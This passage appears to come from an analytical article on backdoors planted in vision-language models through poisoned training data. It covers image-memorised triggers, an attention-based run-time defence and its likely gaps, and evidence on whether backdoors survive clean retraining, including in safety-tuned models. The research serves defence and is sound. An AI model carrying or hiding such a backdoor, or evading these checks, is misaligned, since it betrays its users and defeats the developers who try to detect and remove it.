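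When the trigger is a memorised image, it is even harder for a tester to guess, because it looks like any other photograph. A developer who still has the training set could ask the model to describe each training image and look for answers that are not descriptions. Searching the captions directly would take less computation and find the same planted text. Someone who downloads only the finished model can't run either check, because both require the training data.

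### Blocking the trigger at run time

A defence that checks each input as it arrives doesn't have to find poisoned samples in the data. CleanSight, proposed in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, looks for a change in attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. In the poisoned models studied there, a trigger drew attention away from the user's text and towards the image. For each attention unit in several middle layers, CleanSight computes

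attention to the image / attention to the user's text

It collects these ratios in a list s and compares them with the averages μ and standard deviations σ from a small set of clean inputs:

d = ‖ (s − μ) / σ ‖

If an input's d is higher than that of, say, 99% of the clean inputs, CleanSight treats the input as triggered. It then makes the later layers ignore the parts of the image that received unusually high attention, without changing the model's weights. With this threshold, about 1% of ordinary inputs would also lose part of their image, which is less disruptive than refusing to answer.

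Whether this defence works depends on how the trigger affects the finished model, so the screening arithmetic doesn't apply. Planting one sample instead of 1,000 helps an attacker against it only if fewer poisoned samples produce a less visible change in attention. The main experiments don't test this, because they poisoned 1,500 of the 3,000 samples used to tune LLaVA-1.5-7B. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the three attacks tested had no effect, so there was nothing for the defence to block.

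There are also reasons to doubt that CleanSight would stop an attack like *ImgTrojan*. The CleanSight tests used models poisoned to output a fixed phrase, with training that changed only the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. *ImgTrojan* had little effect when Tao and colleagues trained only the projector. The attack also starts by asking the model to describe the image, a task for which high attention to the image is normal. By the time the harmful request arrives, the jailbreak is already in the conversation as text. CleanSight might still interfere with the model's recall of that text, but this would need a direct test.

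### Training the backdoor away

A developer who suspects a backdoor can train the model further on data known to be clean. The published results seem to conflict.

| Model and backdoor | Later training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, role-reversal text | 10,000 clean image instructions | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fictional-character text | 10,000 clean image instructions | 28.1% | 39.6% |
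| Llama-3.1-8B, complying with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless text samples | Varied with the dose | Nearly 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching to German | 100 corrective examples | High | Below 30% |
| Pythia-6.9B, switching to German | 2,000 corrective examples | High | Nearly 0% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that clean tuning does not reliably remove their backdoor, noting that three of their four success rates stayed about the same or rose. But the four include rates from tests that omit the recall turn, in which the user asks the model for the planted text. The difference between the rates with and without that turn better measures the planted link.

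| Poison text | Gain from the recall turn before clean tuning | Gain after |
|---|---|---|
| Role-reversal | 63.2 points (83.5% against 20.3%) | 1.4 points (20.3% against 18.9%) |
| Fictional-character | 27.7 points (28.1% against 0.4%) | 11.2 points (39.6% against 28.4%) |

On this measure, clean tuning nearly eliminated the effect of the role-reversal text and more than halved that of the fictional-character text. The overall rate for the fictional-character text rose because the model now answered harmful requests more often in general. Without the recall turn, the model's ASR rose from 0.4% to 28.4%.

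The baselines support this reading. Before any tuning, LLaVA-1.5 answered 21.6% of the harmful requests. The later tuning seems to have returned the model to roughly that state, undoing both the poison and the caution that caption training had produced. Its descriptions changed in the same way. The role-reversal model's score on one measure of similarity to the original captions fell from 6.77 to 2.36, close to the untuned model's 1.87. To settle the question, Tao and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the same captions without poison, then tune it on the same 10,000 samples. If that model had also answered 20% to 30% of the requests, little of the backdoor would be left in the poisoned one.

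This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Souly and colleagues' results. Their Llama model refused almost every harmful request that lacked the trigger, so attack success could fall to nearly zero once the backdoor was gone. LLaVA-1.5 had no comparably strong refusal behavior to recover. Souly and colleagues also used ten times as many clean samples, and *ImgTrojan* gives no results for longer tuning.

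The corrective examples, which paired German questions with English answers, worked with far less data because they directly opposed the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues started with GPT-3.5 models trained on 90 or 180 poisoned samples among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success sharply, though not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples almost removed the backdoor, whether or not the model was first trained on 52,000 ordinary instruction samples. Writing the corrective examples required knowing what the backdoor made the model do, but not what triggered it.

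For a jailbreak backdoor, the equivalent correction would pair harmful requests with refusals, which may not work as well. The poisoned Llama training sets already contained such refusals, and the model still learned the backdoor. The correction had an easier task in the German test, because the model was told to answer in English even when the question included a reason not to.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how the poisoned data was mixed with clean data. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia using three mixtures of clean and poisoned batches, and the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with each. During further training on clean data, the three success rates fell at different speeds, and one that at first fell faster than another later ended up higher. A developer therefore can't tell from an attack's initial success rate how much retraining it will take to remove.

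The earlier language-model studies that Souly and colleagues cite also have mixed results. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreak backdoors planted in pretraining mostly did not survive later training, but Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that other backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. The *ImgTrojan* retraining test used a small model with 92 poisoned images, so it doesn't show whether a large VLM would forget a single memorised pair more easily or retain it longer.
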